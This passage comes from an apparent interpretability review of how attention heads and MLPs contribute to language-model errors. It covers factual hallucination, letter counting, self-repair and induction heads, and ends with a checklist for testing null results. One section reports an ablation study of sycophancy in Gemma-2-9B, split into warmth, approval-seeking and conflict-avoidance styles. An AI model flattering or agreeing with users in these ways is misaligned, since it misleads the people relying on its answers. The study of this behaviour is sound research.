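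Earlier work on factual errors found important components outside the attention heads. In *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) took simple factual prompts that Llama-2-7B-chat completed wrongly. They added noise to the input vectors and kept the cases where this reduced the wrong answer's lead. Then they restored one component's output from the original run and measured how much of the lead returned.

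Two groups of components stood out: MLPs in lower layers at the prompt's subject, and heads and MLPs in upper layers at the prompt's last token. Yu and colleagues sorted the errors by which half of the model had the larger effect. It was the lower half in 31.9% of errors, such as answering "January" to a prompt about Orica, an Australian company, and the upper half in the other 68.1%, such as naming Paris as the twin city of Toulouse.

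Every error had to go into one group or the other, so the split alone doesn't establish two mechanisms. But the groups also differed in how much information lower MLPs wrote about the right answer, which is evidence for two. In the first group, they wrote much less than when the model answered correctly, apparently because the model lacked the knowledge. In the second, they wrote about as much, so the model apparently had the knowledge but failed to select it.

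Yu and colleagues describe the lower MLPs and upper heads as a two-step pipeline for recalling facts. A search restricted to pairs of heads would miss the MLP step. But they didn't test the connection by holding the upper heads fixed, so their evidence for the pipeline is the separate effects of its parts and the order in which those parts developed during training.

Other factual errors come from the prompt. If someone writes in the prompt that the Louvre is in Rome and then asks where it is, the model may recall Paris or copy Rome. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) traced the competition between recall and copying and identified places in the attention pattern where an intervention could strengthen one of them. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen et al., 2025) tried to reproduce and reconcile the findings of that study and two related ones.

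The heads that favoured facts seemed to suppress copying in general rather than false statements specifically, because strengthening them could also suppress correct facts. Heads also behaved differently across subject areas, and larger models had more specialised heads. A head that determines whether the model gives the factual or the copied answer to questions about cities might therefore have no effect on questions about companies. If researchers look for a known circuit in a new domain and find nothing, the circuit may be absent only in that domain.

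### Effects spread over many heads

Counting letters looks like a stronger case for distribution. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than chance. Yet linear probes recovered the right count from the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

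Datta and colleagues used activation patching to look for the heads that bring the count there, or the information needed to work it out, with prompts that differed in the word, the letter or both. The effects were scattered over many layers, and most restored less than 5% of the right count's lead. No head had an attention pattern that suggested a special role in carrying letters. They conclude that the information is fragmented across many heads.

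That is plausible, but the experiment leaves other possibilities open:

- The main experiments restored one component at a time, which can miss heads that are useful only together.
- Datta and colleagues looked at the attention patterns of heads with a restoration score of at least 0.3 and found nothing interpretable. Some heads evidently had sizeable effects, and a head can carry useful information without an obvious pattern.
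- They patched only pairs in which the right count was ahead in the original run. The null result is therefore about how models reach right answers, and a model that nearly always says "1" may reach many of those by luck.

The errors may arise in later layers. On prompts that the models got wrong, the logit lens showed the right count becoming less probable relative to the model's answer in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probability gap between the two grew by about 9 percentage points in the final layer's attention and 8 in its MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late change, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP. These results come from reading intermediate layers, not from ablations, so they are weaker evidence than the word "suppression" suggests.

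Jain and colleagues removed heads in groups in their study of three styles of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They also zeroed each of 96 heads in six layers of Gemma-2-9B and measured the disruption as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after. They counted a head as selective for a style if removing it disrupted that style more than 1.5 times as much as it disrupted the other two on average.

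Twenty-six heads were selective for warmth, but none were selective for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Two heads the researchers expected to be selective for those styles had almost no effect, with a divergence below 0.00025 for every style. This null result applies only to selective heads among the 96 tested, a seventh of the model's total, and some heads mattered for all three styles. The measure also counts any change in the next word, whether or not it makes the reply less sycophantic.

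Jain and colleagues next removed pairs of heads involved in the warm style and divided the joint effect by the sum of the single effects. For heads 9 and 3 in layer 22, the ratio was 1.74, which they interpret as synergy. For heads 10 and 11 in the same layer, it was 0.235, which they interpret as redundancy. Neither interpretation follows from the ratio, because divergences don't add up the way logits do. If removing one head shifts the logits slightly by $u$ and removing another shifts them by $v$, then

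$$D(u+v) \approx D(u) + D(v) + \text{Cov}(u, v)$$

where $D$ is the divergence and the covariance is taken over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities. It is positive when the two shifts favour the same tokens and negative when they oppose each other. Two heads with identical, completely independent effects would have a ratio of 2, so 1.74 is no evidence that the heads cooperate.

The low ratio is stranger because it implies that removing both heads changed the output *less* than removing the stronger one alone. If each head could compensate for the other's removal, removing both should do more damage than expected from removing each one alone. The two heads' effects probably partly cancel, which is closer to competition than to backup.

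The group removals are better evidence of distribution. Zeroing ten leading heads together had between 1.6% and 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a whole layer's output, depending on the style. But the result depended heavily on the choice of group. For the warm style, removing the top six heads gave a divergence of 0.006, while removing the top ten gave 0.070. Testing only the top six would have suggested that these heads hardly mattered even as a group.

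### Self-repair and backup heads

In the fourth row of the table at the start of this section, the model responds to the loss of a head. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named player plays. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced the layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

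One would expect the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since the removal might also damage later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. The difference comes from changes in those later layers. If $c_k$ is the direct contribution of the removed component, and $c_j$ and $c'_j$ are the contributions of a later component before and after the removal, then, with the final normalisation held constant,

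$$\text{fall in the logit} = c_k + \sum_{j>k} (c_j - c'_j)$$

Suppose the removed component contributed 3 logits. A later attention layer then contributes 1.5 more than before, and an MLP that used to subtract 2 now subtracts only 1. The logit falls by just 0.5, although the removed component had supplied most of it.

McGrath and colleagues saw both kinds of response. When they removed the attention output of layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed substantially more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. Only the first response is a backup in the ordinary sense, while the second is an opposing contribution that shrinks along with what it opposes. Both help offset the drop in the logit, so an ablation would understate the removed layer's role in either case.

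The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random components during training, so self-repair can arise without it. The compensation was only partial. These examples also involve whole layers and correct facts, so they can't show how often a single head that contributes to an *error* has a backup. The backup name movers in GPT-2 show that single heads can have backups, and *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* cites later work by Rushing and Nanda as confirming self-repair at scale.

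Removing a single head can mislead even when no other component changes in response. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The model received two labelled images, then a third image from the same class as one of them. It had to find the matching image and copy its label, as an induction circuit does. All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour.

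The trained model was 99.99% accurate. When Singh and colleagues removed any one second-layer head except the strongest, accuracy barely changed, and removing only the strongest left it at about 98%. Accuracy was also about 98% when the strongest was the only second-layer head left. Several other heads did well alone too, roughly in line with how strongly they attended to the right label, so the small effects of removing single heads don't show that the heads matter little.

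Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, with each one increasing the correct label's lead. That lead is normally so large that losing one head's contribution rarely changes the answer. Measuring the logit margin might have revealed the contributions directly. This differs from self-repair, where removing a head barely changes even the margin.

This small model also contains a chain between layers. Singh and colleagues removed the first-layer heads while the second layer kept its original attention patterns and values. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so almost everything the first-layer heads contributed to the answer went through the second layer.

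The connections between individual heads were harder to see. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to do better than chance. If several senders feed several receivers in this way, removing one sender or cutting one connection may have little effect, even when the task depends on the chain as a whole. The model is tiny and the task is artificial, but the result is a clear reason for caution when testing language models one pair of heads at a time.

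### Checking a null result

A researcher who finds no chain behind an error can narrow down the reason with five steps.

1. **State what the search could have found.** This means reporting which layers, positions and types of component it covered, and the smallest change in the logit margin that it could have detected with the available prompts. Counting changed answers isn't enough, as the results for Phi show.

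2. **Remove the candidates together.** One can start with all the heads in a block of layers and then try smaller groups, using random groups from the same layers as controls. If even the large groups leave the margin alone, the heads in those layers probably aren't needed for the error. A joint effect close to the sum of the single effects suggests distribution, and a larger one suggests that the heads compensate for one another. Very large removals may just break the model, so its performance on unrelated prompts needs checking too.

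3. **Keep only one head.** After removing the whole group, the researcher restores its members one at a time and measures how much of the wrong answer's lead returns. This can identify a head that is sufficient even though the model doesn't need it. It can miss heads that work only in combination, so restoring pairs is a sensible next step.

4. **Freeze later components.** Holding everything after a head at its original output prevents self-repair and shows what the head contributes directly. For a suspected sender, this would also block the chain that the researcher is looking for. In that case, the proposed receivers and the components that carry their output to the answer have to stay free, while possible backups stay fixed. This step can't replace the joint removal, because it doesn't expose duplicate suppliers.

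5. **Run a positive control.** The same code, measure and number of prompts should be able to detect a chain that is known to exist in the same model, such as an induction circuit on repeated text. If they miss it, their failure to find a chain behind an error means little. Finding it is only moderately reassuring, because induction is often strong and an error may depend on something much weaker. A better control would be about as weak as the chain that the researcher wants to rule out.
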